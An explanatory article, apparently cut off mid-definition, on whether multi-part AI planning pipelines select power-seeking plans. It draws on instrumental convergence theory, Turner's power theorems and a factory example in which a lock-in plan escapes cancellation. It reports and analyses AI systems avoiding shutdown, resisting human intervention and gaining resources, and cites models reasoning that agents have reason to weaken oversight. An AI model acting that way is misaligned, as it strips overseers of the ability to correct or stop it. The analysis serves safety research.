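# Whether plan evaluators in multi-part AI systems favor plans that gain power

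## How a system that separates proposing, scoring and acting chooses a plan

Some AI systems, called *pipelines*, divide the work of planning among several parts. A *proposer* writes candidate plans. An *evaluator*, which may be a person or an AI model, scores them using a *criterion*, the rule that turns a plan or its predicted outcome into a score. A *selection rule* then picks a plan based on the scores, most simply the one with the highest score, and one or more *executors* carry it out.

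AI safety researchers are interested in pipelines because of an older worry about single agents. A system's *power* is, loosely, the range of outcomes it can bring about from its position, and money, equipment, allies and freedom from interruption all tend to widen that range. A capable AI agent with a goal of its own might gather these things because they would help with almost any goal, and people might then be unable to stop it. A pipeline seems to remove the agent that would do this, but it is less clear that it prevents power-seeking plans. A *power-seeking plan* is one that gains resources, options or freedom from interference beyond what the task needs, whether or not anything in the system wanted power.

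### Drexler's open agency model

*The Open Agency Model* (2023), by the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler, is an early and much-discussed case for building advanced AI as a pipeline. Drexler wants to replace the picture of a single agent that holds the goals, makes the plans (possibly in a form that nobody else can read) and acts on them, while people on the outside try to keep control of it. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, do not have to work this way. They produce varied outputs, which can include plans, in response to a prompt and a random seed, and most of those outputs are discarded.

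In Drexler's scheme, several generative models first receive a prompt that states the goal and may include a budget, a rough sketch of the answer or precedents to follow. The models then return different plans. Other parts of the system must act on the chosen plan, so the proposer has to write it in a form they can interpret. Drexler expects that people will often be able to read it too, and considers a badly explained plan a good candidate for rejection.

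Critics then compare the plans. Drexler wants these critics to be diverse and independent, so that one critic's mistake does not determine the choice. In a follow-up essay, *Role Architectures* (2023), Drexler calls the final choice "a human function", with AI models supplying evaluations and explanations. However, the design does not require a person to choose. One reader who defended Drexler's post in the comments pointed out that an AI model could judge whether a plan's projected outcome meets the users' preferences, and that it would have to do so for very detailed plans, since people could not check them line by line. The system could therefore let a person choose or automatically select the plan with the highest score, and a person who relies heavily on the scores may choose much as the automatic rule would.

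Once a plan is chosen, the work is divided into tasks, each with a schedule, a budget and some form of accountability. Different agents take different tasks and proceed in small steps, while separate monitors watch the results and prompt changes to the plan. According to *Role Architectures*, this structure is meant to keep the stakes of any one proposal, evaluation or action low. People could then take on ambitious projects using models that usually do roughly what people want but occasionally make serious mistakes.

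Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, compares this arrangement to the way institutions already run large projects: planning teams draw up alternatives, decision-makers choose, operational units work within budgets, and reviewers report problems. A Moon mission can succeed this way even though nobody involved understands all of it. Drexler thinks the model suits large projects such as developing a drug or building a factory, while a single agent is enough for driving a car or playing a board game.

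The scheme describes roles and the relationships between them, and Drexler warns against reading it as a claim about separate machines. Large models of any capability level could fill any or all of the roles, and one model could fill every role under different prompts. *Role Architectures* treats this as an advantage, since adding a role may then require little more than a new prompt. But if the proposer and the evaluator are the same model, they probably share some blind spots, and the independence that Drexler asks of the critics has to come from another source.

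### Pipelines in use

Systems of roughly this shape now exist, and they give some idea of how the roles work in practice.

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) covers proposing and scoring but not acting. A scientist sets a research goal, and a "generation agent" proposes hypotheses. A "reflection agent" reviews them for correctness, quality and novelty. A "ranking agent" then runs a tournament that compares ideas in pairs, partly through simulated debates, and another agent refines and combines the top-ranked ideas for another round. All these agents run on Google's Gemini model. The system stops at a written research proposal for the scientist to review, leaving any action to people.

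In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a system that carries out plans as well as making them. Its planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full software specification, and a second agent, the generator, writes the code. An evaluator then clicks through the running program as a user would and grades it on several criteria. Each criterion has a minimum score, and the evaluator sends the work back if it fails any of them. In the first version, the evaluator also reviewed proposals before the work began. The generator proposed what it would build in each stretch of work and how to verify it, and the two agents negotiated until they agreed. The same model, Claude, filled all three roles.

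Rajasekaran split the roles because agents that graded their own work tended to praise it, even when a human observer could see that it was mediocre. The separate evaluator was also lenient at first. In early runs it would find a real fault and then produce reasons to approve the work anyway. But making a standalone evaluator skeptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

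Rajasekaran also describes an earlier version of the system that designed web pages. Its criteria included a phrase about the best designs being "museum quality", and the designs drifted toward a particular look that Rajasekaran had not fully anticipated. The pages also tended to grow more complex each round as the generator responded to feedback. In both cases, scoring pushed the output in a direction that nobody had asked for, though neither is an example of power-seeking, and both are one engineer's impressions rather than the results of a controlled experiment.

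### The two claims in instrumental convergence

The worry about single agents rests on a thesis called *instrumental convergence*, which holds that the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources, help with most final goals. In the standard statement of the thesis, *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) lists five things an agent would have reason to want almost regardless of its goal: its own continued existence, the preservation of its present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. An agent that calculates digits of pi and an agent that makes paperclips have unrelated final goals, but both could use more matter and energy.

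Bostrom's definition combines a claim about what is useful to have with a prediction about behavior, joined by the words "implying that". The claim is that attaining these things "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many goals in many situations. The prediction is that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that the prediction does not follow. Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which might well help with various ends but which Gallow is not at all likely to attempt, because the money is not worth the time and the attempt could fail. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what must be given up to get it, the risks and the alternatives, as well as on how good it would be to have. Gallow also imagines a superintelligent agent whose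 only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources first would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the delivery.

Bostrom partly allows for this. An agent that has no easy way to acquire resources, or lacks the technology to make use of them, may often find that acquiring them isn't worth the effort. But when acquiring them takes no effort, Bostrom thinks even a modest goal gives little protection. An agent that maximizes its expected success at making 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and then keep collecting resources to count them again, as long as it had nothing better to do. So the disagreement is more about how much effort resources take to get, and what else the agent could be doing, than about whether resources are useful.

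In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney puts the claim that power is a convergent goal into decision-theoretic terms and finds at least an element of truth in it. But it is not always possible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals, and this limits what the claim can predict. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

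### From agents to plans

Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* accepts the thesis for systems that persistently pursue unbounded goals, which would favor resources and self-preservation and might get around constraints to secure them. But Drexler denies that highly capable systems must pursue goals this way. The original post contrasts a single agent, in which "open-ended goals may motivate secret plans to gain power", with an agency, in which tasks are bounded and come with limits on time and money. The later essay goes further, claiming that bounded tasks do not give rise to convergent instrumental goals at all, because finishing an assignment on time and on budget rewards using fewer resources.

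Even if such limits work as intended, they apply most directly to the tasks that the parts perform, and keeping a proposer's task small does not by itself keep the plan it produces small. *Role Architectures* notes in passing that "proposing long-term plans can be a short-term episodic task". A proposer can finish its job in a minute, keep no memory of it and have no stake in the result, yet its plan may run for ten years and involve a great deal of money.

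Bostrom's second claim, as Bostrom states it, requires an agent that sees the use of some resource and pursues it, and a pipeline may contain no such agent. His first claim does not depend on motives. If spare resources raise the chance of success for most goals, an evaluator that predicts success accurately will tend to give plans credit for securing them, and that credit will count in a plan's favor when the system selects the highest score. Gallow's objection also applies, since an evaluator that properly accounts for delay and expense will lower the same plan's score. Which effect is larger depends on the criterion and the plans available.

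The question is whether the system can still select a power-seeking plan when the proposer only writes plans and the evaluator only scores them. Others have raised versions of this question. *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, describes a language model with no goals of its own that writes a program that then behaves like an agent. The model doesn't need to intend this. It is enough that a useful tool was plausibly available and that the helpful agent whose writing the model was imitating would have known about it. In a reply to Drexler's post, one reader objected that there would be "immense optimization pressure for getting a larger budget" even if each agent mostly did what people intended.

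### A factory by a fixed date

Suppose a company asks a pipeline for a plan to have a new factory running by a fixed date. The proposer returns three candidate plans.

- **The direct plan** buys the site, orders the materials and machines that the design calls for, and builds.
- **The reserve plan** first secures spare supplies and money: a second supplier for the critical parts, extra stock, and a line of credit well above the estimated cost. Then it builds.
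- **The lock-in plan** does everything in the reserve plan and also makes the project hard to cancel, for instance by signing contracts with heavy termination fees.

The evaluator scores each plan by estimating the chance that the factory will be running on the date. The selection rule picks the plan with the highest score. Executors then place the orders, sign the contracts and manage the construction, and monitors report on progress.

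The direct plan gains nothing beyond what the task needs, so it is not power-seeking. The lock-in plan is, because it gains freedom from interference by the company that asked for the factory. The reserve plan is harder to classify, because a well-planned project keeps some spares. It becomes power-seeking when the reserves exceed what the job requires, and people could reasonably disagree about where that point lies. The criterion does not help settle this, because it measures only the chance of meeting the date, not the money tied up in reserves or the company's ability to change its mind.

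Nothing would look odd to the executors either. A purchasing agent that orders a second set of transformers on time and within its budget has completed a bounded task, and so has the agent that signs a contract with a large termination fee. But the contract weakens the last stage of Drexler's scheme, because the monitors can still recommend stopping the project, but the company will have to pay that fee to follow their advice.

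## Why extra resources and options raise a plan's score

The three factory plans differ in how many things can stop them. Suppose the evaluator estimates three independent risks: a 10% chance that a shortage of materials or money delays the factory past the date, a 5% chance that the company cancels the project, and a 10% chance of a technical failure, such as a production line that never works properly. Suppose also that the reserve plan's spare supplies and credit remove the risk of shortage, and that the lock-in plan's termination fees remove the risk of cancellation as well.

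The factory opens on time only if none of these things happens, so the evaluator multiplies the chances of avoiding each one.

| Plan | No shortage | No cancellation | No technical failure | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.7695 |
| Reserve | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Lock-in | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The lock-in plan has the highest score, so the system selects it. The calculation doesn't include power, and the evaluator has nothing to gain from the result. Its forecast is correct if the risks are as stated. A cancellation lowers a plan's score just as a shortage does, because either would leave the company without a working factory on the target date.

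The criterion in the example sets the costs of the reserves and the termination fees at zero. An evaluator could instead subtract these costs, in the same units as the score. The reserves raise the score by 0.0855, from 0.7695 to 0.855, so if they cost more than that, the direct plan scores higher than the reserve plan. The termination fees add a further 0.045, so if they cost more than that, the reserve plan scores higher than the lock-in plan.

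Some drawbacks lower a plan's score without a separate term for them. If arranging the reserves leaves so little time for testing that the technical risk rises from 10% to more than 19%, the direct plan scores higher. Gallow's milk-fetching agent faces a drawback of this kind. But a plan that removes one risk can add a good deal of new risk and still score higher. The reserve plan would outscore the direct plan even if securing the reserves carried almost a 10% chance of wrecking the whole project.

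The additions also reinforce each other. Preventing cancellation would add 0.0405 to the direct plan's score, but it adds 0.045 to the reserve plan's, because cancellation lowers the score more when the project is otherwise likely to succeed. Making a plan more reliable in harmless ways therefore slightly increases the reward for making it hard to cancel.

All of this depends on the risks being independent. If the company only cancelled projects that were about to fail for technical reasons, and the evaluator accounted for this, preventing cancellation would add nothing to the score. An evaluator that treated the risks as independent would overrate the lock-in plan.

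### Plans and the futures they leave open

The factory example has a single goal and invented numbers. Instrumental convergence is the broader claim that extra resources and options would help with many different goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney works out when this claim is true, assuming little about the goal.

Tarsney represents a situation as a *decision tree*. At some points an agent chooses a branch, and at others chance determines the branch, with known probabilities. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies which branch the agent will take at each of its choice points. Following a strategy gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls the resulting set of probabilities a *lottery*. Each position in the tree offers a set of lotteries, one for every strategy the agent could follow from there, including strategies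 that make some choices at random.

The agent gives each outcome a utility, a number between 0 and 1, and picks the strategy with the highest average utility. A position is therefore worth as much to the agent as the best lottery available there. Adding lotteries can raise this value but never lower it, since the agent can ignore the ones it doesn't want.

An evaluator fits this description if it scores plans by their predicted outcomes and the selection rule takes the highest score. However, a plan that settles every later step has only one probability distribution over outcomes. A second supplier doesn't raise such a plan's score unless the plan includes switching to that supplier when the first one fails. If the plan leaves later decisions to the executors, the evaluator has to predict what they will do. Options raise the score only when the evaluator predicts that someone will use them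 well.

To study what holds when the goal is unknown, Tarsney considers an agent whose utilities are randomly generated under three conditions. First, no outcome is favored in advance, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals. Second, every range of possible goals has a nonzero probability. Third, the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. In a pipeline, this agent can represent an evaluator whose criterion we don't know.

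The agent now chooses between two positions, one of which has more power by some definition. Power in that sense is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the more powerful one, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each of these has to hold for every way of generating the utilities that meets the three conditions.

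### Three definitions of power

Under the simplest definition of power, *inclusion*, one position has more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney shows (Proposition 1) that power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent.

The proof begins with the fact that the larger set contains the best lottery in the smaller set, so the more powerful position is never worse. A standard theorem in geometry implies that some assignment of utilities ranks the larger set's extra lottery above everything in the smaller set. Small changes to those utilities don't affect this ranking, so a random agent has some chance of sharing it, and an agent that does will choose the larger set. In the remaining cases, the agent may be indifferent, and it then chooses at random. Overall, it picks the more powerful position more than half the time, though possibly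 only slightly more.

*Interiority* is a more demanding sense of power. With three possible outcomes, one can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for the outcomes. A position has more power in this sense if its set of lotteries surrounds the other position's set with room on every side. Proposition 2 shows that such power is absolutely convergent. Whatever lottery the agent likes best in the smaller set, the larger set contains one with slightly more probability on a better outcome and slightly less on a worse one. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will therefore choose the larger set.

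Both definitions require the more powerful position to offer every lottery that the weaker one offers. *Permuted inclusion* requires only that the weaker position's lotteries be among the stronger one's after some relabeling of the outcomes. A position from which an agent can produce steel or glass may then have more power than one from which it can produce only cement, even though the first position doesn't offer cement.

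According to Proposition 3, permuted inclusion is weakly convergent but not strictly so. Because the random agent favors no outcome in advance, it is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or a relabeled copy of that set. Adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive, but it may not make it more attractive either. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes, here called A, B and C. One position offers a single lottery that gives A probability 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. The other offers a choice between two lotteries, one that gives A 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6, and one that gives A 1/6, B 2/3 and C 1/6. The position with the choice has more power by this definition. Yet an agent that prefers A to B will always choose the single lottery, an agent that prefers B to A will always choose the other position, and the two preferences are equally likely. A further result restores strict convergence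 if the larger set also extends beyond the relabeled lotteries in every direction. Permutation theorems in reinforcement learning use the same kind of relabeling to count goals.

### Survival, information and money

An agent that no longer exists cannot act, so only one lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes) is open to it. If it survives, it can usually produce the same lottery by doing nothing, and others by acting. Survival therefore offers more power by inclusion, and Tarsney thinks it typically meets the stricter interiority condition too.

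The same reasoning applies to a project. A cancelled factory project has one future, while the managers of a live project can continue or stop. But the termination fees in the lock-in plan remove the option to stop for free. The plan therefore lacks an option that the reserve plan offers, so Proposition 1 does not imply that it ranks higher. The lock-in plan scores higher only because the evaluator's criterion gives no value to stopping.

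Free information also never reduces the set of lotteries, since an agent can always ignore it. Suppose the company could survey the ground for free before choosing a foundation. Ignoring the survey gives the same prospects as having no survey, and using it may give better ones. Good's theorem is the closely related result that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected utility. A real survey takes time and money, so it can lower a plan's score.

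Money, energy and computing power come closest to interiority, because they may improve an agent's chances whatever its goal. Tarsney considers this connection more tenuous than the others, since it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that a resource helps with every possible end. The factory's spare transformers would help with many construction projects but not with a legal dispute. A line of credit would help with both, although using it would leave the company less room to borrow for anything else.

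Gallow objects that power defined as a cost-free ability is useful by definition, which makes the thesis easy to prove and uninteresting. Tarsney grants that the first two propositions are elementary and that real choices will rarely if ever meet their conditions exactly, because nearly every action closes off something, but replies that the propositions still have consequences for choices that involve a cost. Any agent that cares about the outcome will accept a small enough risk of a bad result to reach a position with more power by interiority, and may do so for a position with more power only by inclusion. How much risk the agent will accept depends on the goal, and in the factory example it was almost 10% for the reserves.

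Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, present an older model that divides a universe into regions where an agent can spend resources on actions, some of which produce new resources. They call a course of action a "cheap lunch" if it needs some resources but causes no permanent net loss of them, such as making solar panels that later return the energy it took to build them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, but resources gained there would let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy gathers resources in that region. This remains true if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

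In the factory example, a neighboring division's warehouse could correspond to that region. If the criterion ignores the other division, a plan that takes its spare transformers will score higher if they raise the chance of meeting the date even slightly. Giving the warehouse some weight in the criterion protects it only if that weight exceeds the gain from taking them. However, the theorems describe an agent that finds the best possible strategy, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model may have little bearing on what more limited algorithms would find. An evaluator that is given three plans doesn't search for others, so it can reward taking the transformers only if a proposer has included that in one of the plans.

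### Where comparisons of power run out

Many pairs of options have no ranking under any of these definitions. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and reliably predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

The proof uses two positions, illustrated here with ten outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. An agent that dislikes only one outcome, which Tarsney calls "easy to please", gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and about 0.92 from the second. An agent that likes only one outcome, which he calls "hard to please", gets about 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. Unless we know which kind is more common, we can't say which position a random agent is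 likely to choose.

Evaluators can differ in what they give credit for. If a company would accept almost any factory that isn't on a flood plain, its evaluator will give most credit to protection against that one mistake. If only one exact design will do, the evaluator will give more credit to whatever makes that design more likely to work. Plans favored in either case may gather extra resources, but we can't infer from the usefulness of power alone which resources they will gather, or whether they will outscore a plan that gathers none.

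An agent's choices are easier to predict when near-absolute power is within reach. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for an agent that maximizes expected utility, because the agent can use absolute power to get its favorite outcome, whatever that is. A position's value also changes smoothly as the lotteries it offers (probability distributions over outcomes) change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney expects most such agents to find it tempting unless they can already expect very good results without it or the drawbacks of seeking it are very large. The thesis may be of relatively little use for prediction in a world with many competing powers, where nobody can hope to get close to absolute power and trying is dangerous.

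The factory scores quantify the first of those exceptions. The direct plan already has a 0.7695 chance of success, so extra power could add at most 0.2305 to its score. If the direct plan scored 0.99, power could add at most 0.01, and a small cost or risk would cancel the gain. But if gaining power adds no cost or risk, a rule that picks the highest-scoring plan will pick the one that gains power whether its advantage is 0.001 or 0.2.

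These results don't settle how AI systems will behave. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like randomly generated goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading defenses of the thesis fail to establish a version strong enough to support fears of existential catastrophe. The goals are also better known in a pipeline, because somebody has written the criterion and can check whether spare resources help meet it.

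### Plans that include better planning

Kokotajlo and Kumar (2021) argue in *P₂B* (short for "Plan to P₂B Better") that "most good plans involve taking steps to make better plans." They argue that every familiar convergent goal is a way to get more or better planning toward the goal one already has. "Planning" here includes carrying out the plan.

Some steps of this kind make a planner better at planning, for example by giving it new data or faster algorithms. Others give it better options, such as more resources or a better location. A third group adds planners with the same goal, by recruiting allies or building successors, or keeps the existing planner running. Self-preservation belongs in this group because it keeps a planner that already has the right goal. Glancing up from a phone to find the door is a small example of such a step, because it gives the person better information to act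 on moments later.

Kokotajlo and Kumar explain the pattern as passing the buck. When a planner sees no obvious series of actions that will achieve a goal, it can put something else, usually its own future self, in a better position to achieve it. This suits long projects because planners can't foresee everything at the start. In the factory example, the direct plan might add a review halfway through construction, with authority to change the design. If the review catches half of the technical failures, the plan's score rises from 0.7695 to about 0.812. Few people would call this power-seeking. A permanent project office with its own budget, staff and political allies would also provide more planning toward the same goal, but the company would find it much harder to close.

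The paper acknowledges that its claim is close to true by definition, because it defines planning and improvement so broadly, and offers the claim as a useful way of thinking about agency. One reader objected that one could just as easily say better planning serves the acquisition of resources, since it lets a planner use resources it couldn't use before. The distinction makes little difference for an evaluator, because better planning and more resources both raise the forecast.

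There is also a limit to how much preparation helps. A planner that only improved its planning would never achieve anything, and Kokotajlo and Kumar say that it should take actions that lead directly to the goal whenever obvious ones are available. A deadline partly enforces this, since a plan that prepares for too long will miss it. If the goal has no deadline, an evaluator has less reason to mark such a plan down.

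### Human override as a cost

One party can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza in which everyone would go along with anyone's suggestion, so each member has absolute power over the toppings. When people want different things and won't defer to each other, one person's gain in power can reduce another's. The factory's spare supplies leave the company free to change its mind, though it has already spent money on them. The termination fees work by restricting that freedom.

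In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that the human power to stop or redirect an AI agent lowers the agent's expected success under almost any goal. The claim covers goals that take time to achieve and do not by definition require human welfare. It assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled, meaning that the agent gives human intervention no credit for correcting the goal or the agent's own mistakes. Under these conditions, the more likely people are to intervene, the less the agent can expect to achieve, if their ability to intervene, the resources they supply and the damage an intervention does stay the same.

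Clark calculates the reduction by multiplying the probability of intervention by the expected loss if it happens. In the reserve plan, the company has a 0.05 probability of cancelling, and a cancellation eliminates a 0.90 chance of success, so the reduction is 0.045. The lock-in plan gains exactly this amount. Clark describes the claim as "nearly analytic", meaning that it follows almost directly from its assumptions, and the factory calculation supports this.

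Clark's argument is about an agent that wants its goal to survive. It leaves out goals that can be achieved through delegation without the agent's continued operation, and Clark concedes that it applies only where an agent's goals persist over time. A pipeline's evaluator may have no stake in anything, and systems that provide short, separate services, as Drexler proposes, might not have goals that persist. But the plan continues long after the evaluator has finished with it, so the subtraction still works if we apply the condition about continued operation to the plan instead of the evaluator.

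Clark's agent searches for a way to avoid the loss by comparing several responses to human control and picking the one with the best expected result. This search doesn't carry over to an evaluator, which compares only the plans it receives. Even for an agent, Clark says, the reduction is "a regret, not a plan" if no available action would make it smaller without unacceptable downsides. An evaluator is in that position whenever every proposed plan leaves the company equally free to cancel. The lock-in plan's advantage of 0.045 matters only after a proposer has thought of termination fees, for whatever reason.

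Language models can make at least the first part of this inference. Clark gave eight models from different developers a neutral description of the assumptions and asked what followed from them. In the main experiment, 76 of 79 answers stated that possible intervention lowers the agent's expected success, and 60 also concluded that the agent has reason to make intervention less likely or less effective. The first inference alone could lead an evaluator to favor the lock-in plan. However, the models were not scoring plans, so the experiment does not show how often an evaluator would reason this way unprompted.

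Several of the limits that Clark places on the argument also apply to evaluators. If the evaluator scores only the first month of the project, it gives no credit for preventing a cancellation in the eighth month. If the selection rule accepts the first plan that scores above 0.75, the direct plan may be accepted before the others are considered. The argument also establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. If the company had only a 0.1% chance of cancelling, the termination fees would add 0.0009 to the score, and almost any drawback would outweigh that gain.

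The ranking can also change if people's interventions are useful. Suppose the company's engineers carry out the halfway review and catch half of the technical failures, but the lock-in contracts would shut them out. The reserve plan now scores 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, slightly more than the lock-in plan's 0.90. The engineers would have to catch about 47% of the failures to make up for the risk of cancellation. Clark accepts that an agent which expects useful corrections may value human control, but calls this a "wasting asset", because a more competent agent makes fewer mistakes to catch. If the technical risk were only 4%, even a perfect review would not make up for a 5% chance of cancellation. And if a proposer can write contracts that let the engineers in but still prevent the company from cancelling, that plan scores 0.95 and beats both.

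In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether what helps with one goal also serves an agent's goals as a whole. Continuing to operate may help with one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want, so the outcome depends on how the agent weighs them. In the factory, the reserve plan would win only if the evaluator valued the company's freedom to cancel at more than 0.045.

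Thorstad also distinguishes what an agent prefers in general from what it prefers once somebody has asked it to stop. A dog may want to eat something disgusting it has found and still drop it when told to. Similarly, a request to stop may persuade an AI agent that carrying on is dangerous. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also prefer to obey, even if the results are otherwise the same. This is a reasonable point about an agent that is still making decisions when the request arrives. But in the factory pipeline, the evaluator scores the plans before anyone has asked for anything to stop, and the executors have already signed the contracts by the time the company wants to cancel.

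The company could try to make the criterion allow for a change of mind by counting a cancelled project as a success. The reserve plan would then score 0.905, just above the lock-in plan's 0.90. But a plan that provoked the company into cancelling would score even higher. Clark points to earlier work by Soares and colleagues on agents designed to be indifferent to shutdown, which found a similar incentive for an agent to get its own shutdown button pressed.

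## The counting argument that most criteria select from the larger set of outcomes

In the factory example, the criterion was known, and the lock-in plan won because of what it measured. A group of theorems from *reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards, covers cases where the criterion is unknown. According to the theorems, if the outcomes a system can reach only by first gaining power outnumber those it can reach without doing so, most possible criteria lead it to pick an outcome that requires power. This conclusion relies on a special sense of "most" and on several assumptions about the available plans.

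### Power as average optimal value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses *Markov decision processes*, a standard model of sequential decisions. The world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the state and picks an action, and together these determine the probabilities of the next state. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and a *policy* specifies which action to take in each state. The agent adds up the rewards along its path, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The *discount rate* γ is between 0 and 1, and a γ close to 1 describes a patient agent. The *optimal value* of a state is the highest expected total that any policy can achieve from there.

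Optimal value measures how well an agent can do under one reward function. To measure its ability to achieve many different goals, Turner and colleagues average over reward functions drawn from some probability distribution:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the optimal value of state s under the reward function R, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent does not control where it starts. The factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward, however patient the agent is.

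Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in a dead end collects the same reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the dead end has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it will choose the larger of the two rewards, which averages 2/3. If it can visit the other state but has to come straight back, the power is about 0.58 for a very patient agent, because it can collect the second reward only every other step.

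This measure gives every state a number, so it can rank any two states. But the ranking depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the dead end is certain to be the only state with any reward, it has the most power. An agent also won't necessarily go to the state with the higher number. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two-thirds of the random reward functions. Tarsney's proof in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* implies that any measure that ranks every pair of states will have some cases like this.

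### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues avoid depending on one distribution by permuting the rewards. They take a reward function and reassign its rewards among the states. All the reward functions that can result make up the original function's *orbit*. They say that a statement such as "going right is better than going left" holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favor right as favor left, not counting ties.

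In one example, an agent chooses between two small regions. On the left, it can stay in one state forever or alternate between two states. On the right, it has the same options with two other states, and it can also stay in the second state forever. For any reward function that makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their right-hand counterparts makes right strictly better. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so every function that favors left has its own partner that favors right, and left can never have a majority. Because of the extra option, right has a strict majority in some orbits. This holds for both patient and impatient agents.

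The argument counts each member of an orbit once, but these counts aren't probabilities, because Turner and colleagues note that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. The comparisons also work only in pairs. Most reward functions may rank one state above a second, and most may rank the second above a third, but they needn't be the same reward functions. This matters for a pipeline that compares three or more kinds of plan.

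Few environments contain exact copies of this kind. The paper's main theorem needs less symmetry because it covers agents that maximize their long-run average reward. That average depends only on the states or cycles of states where the agent ends up. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player who walks into a ghost is stuck in one "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own scoring. Models of AI agents often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, and the theorem then implies that agents maximizing long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

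The theorem concerns where the agent ends up. A robot that maximizes average reward will tend not to idle forever in the middle of a particular room, but it may well pass through. Shutdown differs only because the agent can't leave it. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents will also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad extends a criticism of the leading defenses of instrumental convergence to theorems of this kind, concentrating on this model.

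### Pac-Man under four selection rules

The results so far describe agents that find the best possible policy, which an evaluator that compares a handful of plans will rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the argument doesn't require finding the best policy.

They reduce Pac-Man to three final outcomes: the player dies, survives and eats a cherry, or survives and eats an apple. Suppose a criterion scores these outcomes 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The six possible orders form one orbit. The table gives the chance of survival under four selection rules.

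| Death | Cherry | Apple | Highest score | Lowest score | Random pick from scores of 3 or more | Best of two random draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8/9 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8/9 |

When the rule picks the outcome with the highest score, four of the six criteria lead to survival and two lead to death. If death, cherry and apple score 10, 5 and 0, swapping the scores of death and cherry gives 5, 10 and 0, and swapping those of death and apple gives 0, 5 and 10. Both new criteria lead to survival. The same swaps turn the other criterion that leads to death into the remaining two that lead to survival. Each criterion that favors death therefore corresponds to two that favor survival.

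Taking the lowest score also leads to survival in four rows, because choosing the worst outcome under one criterion is the same as choosing the best under that criterion with its signs reversed, and the reversed criterion has its own orbit. Picking at random from scores of 3 or more favors survival in two rows and produces a tie between survival and death in the other four. Taking the better of two draws favors survival in four rows.

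Each of the last four columns averages 2/3, which is also the chance of survival if the system picks an outcome at random. None of these rules depends on how the outcomes are labeled, so each outcome is chosen equally often over a whole orbit. Scoring therefore doesn't change the average chance of survival, which is 2/3 because two of the three outcomes involve survival. It does affect which criteria lead to death. Under the first criterion in the table, a rule that takes the highest score always picks death, while a random pick does so a third of the time.

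### The theorem about retargetable procedures

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if permuting its criterion can move its choice from the first set to the second. In Pac-Man, there are two ways to move the choice from death to survival.

To get a number out of this, they define an *n-retargetable* procedure. Let A be a smaller set of outcomes and B a larger one. The procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

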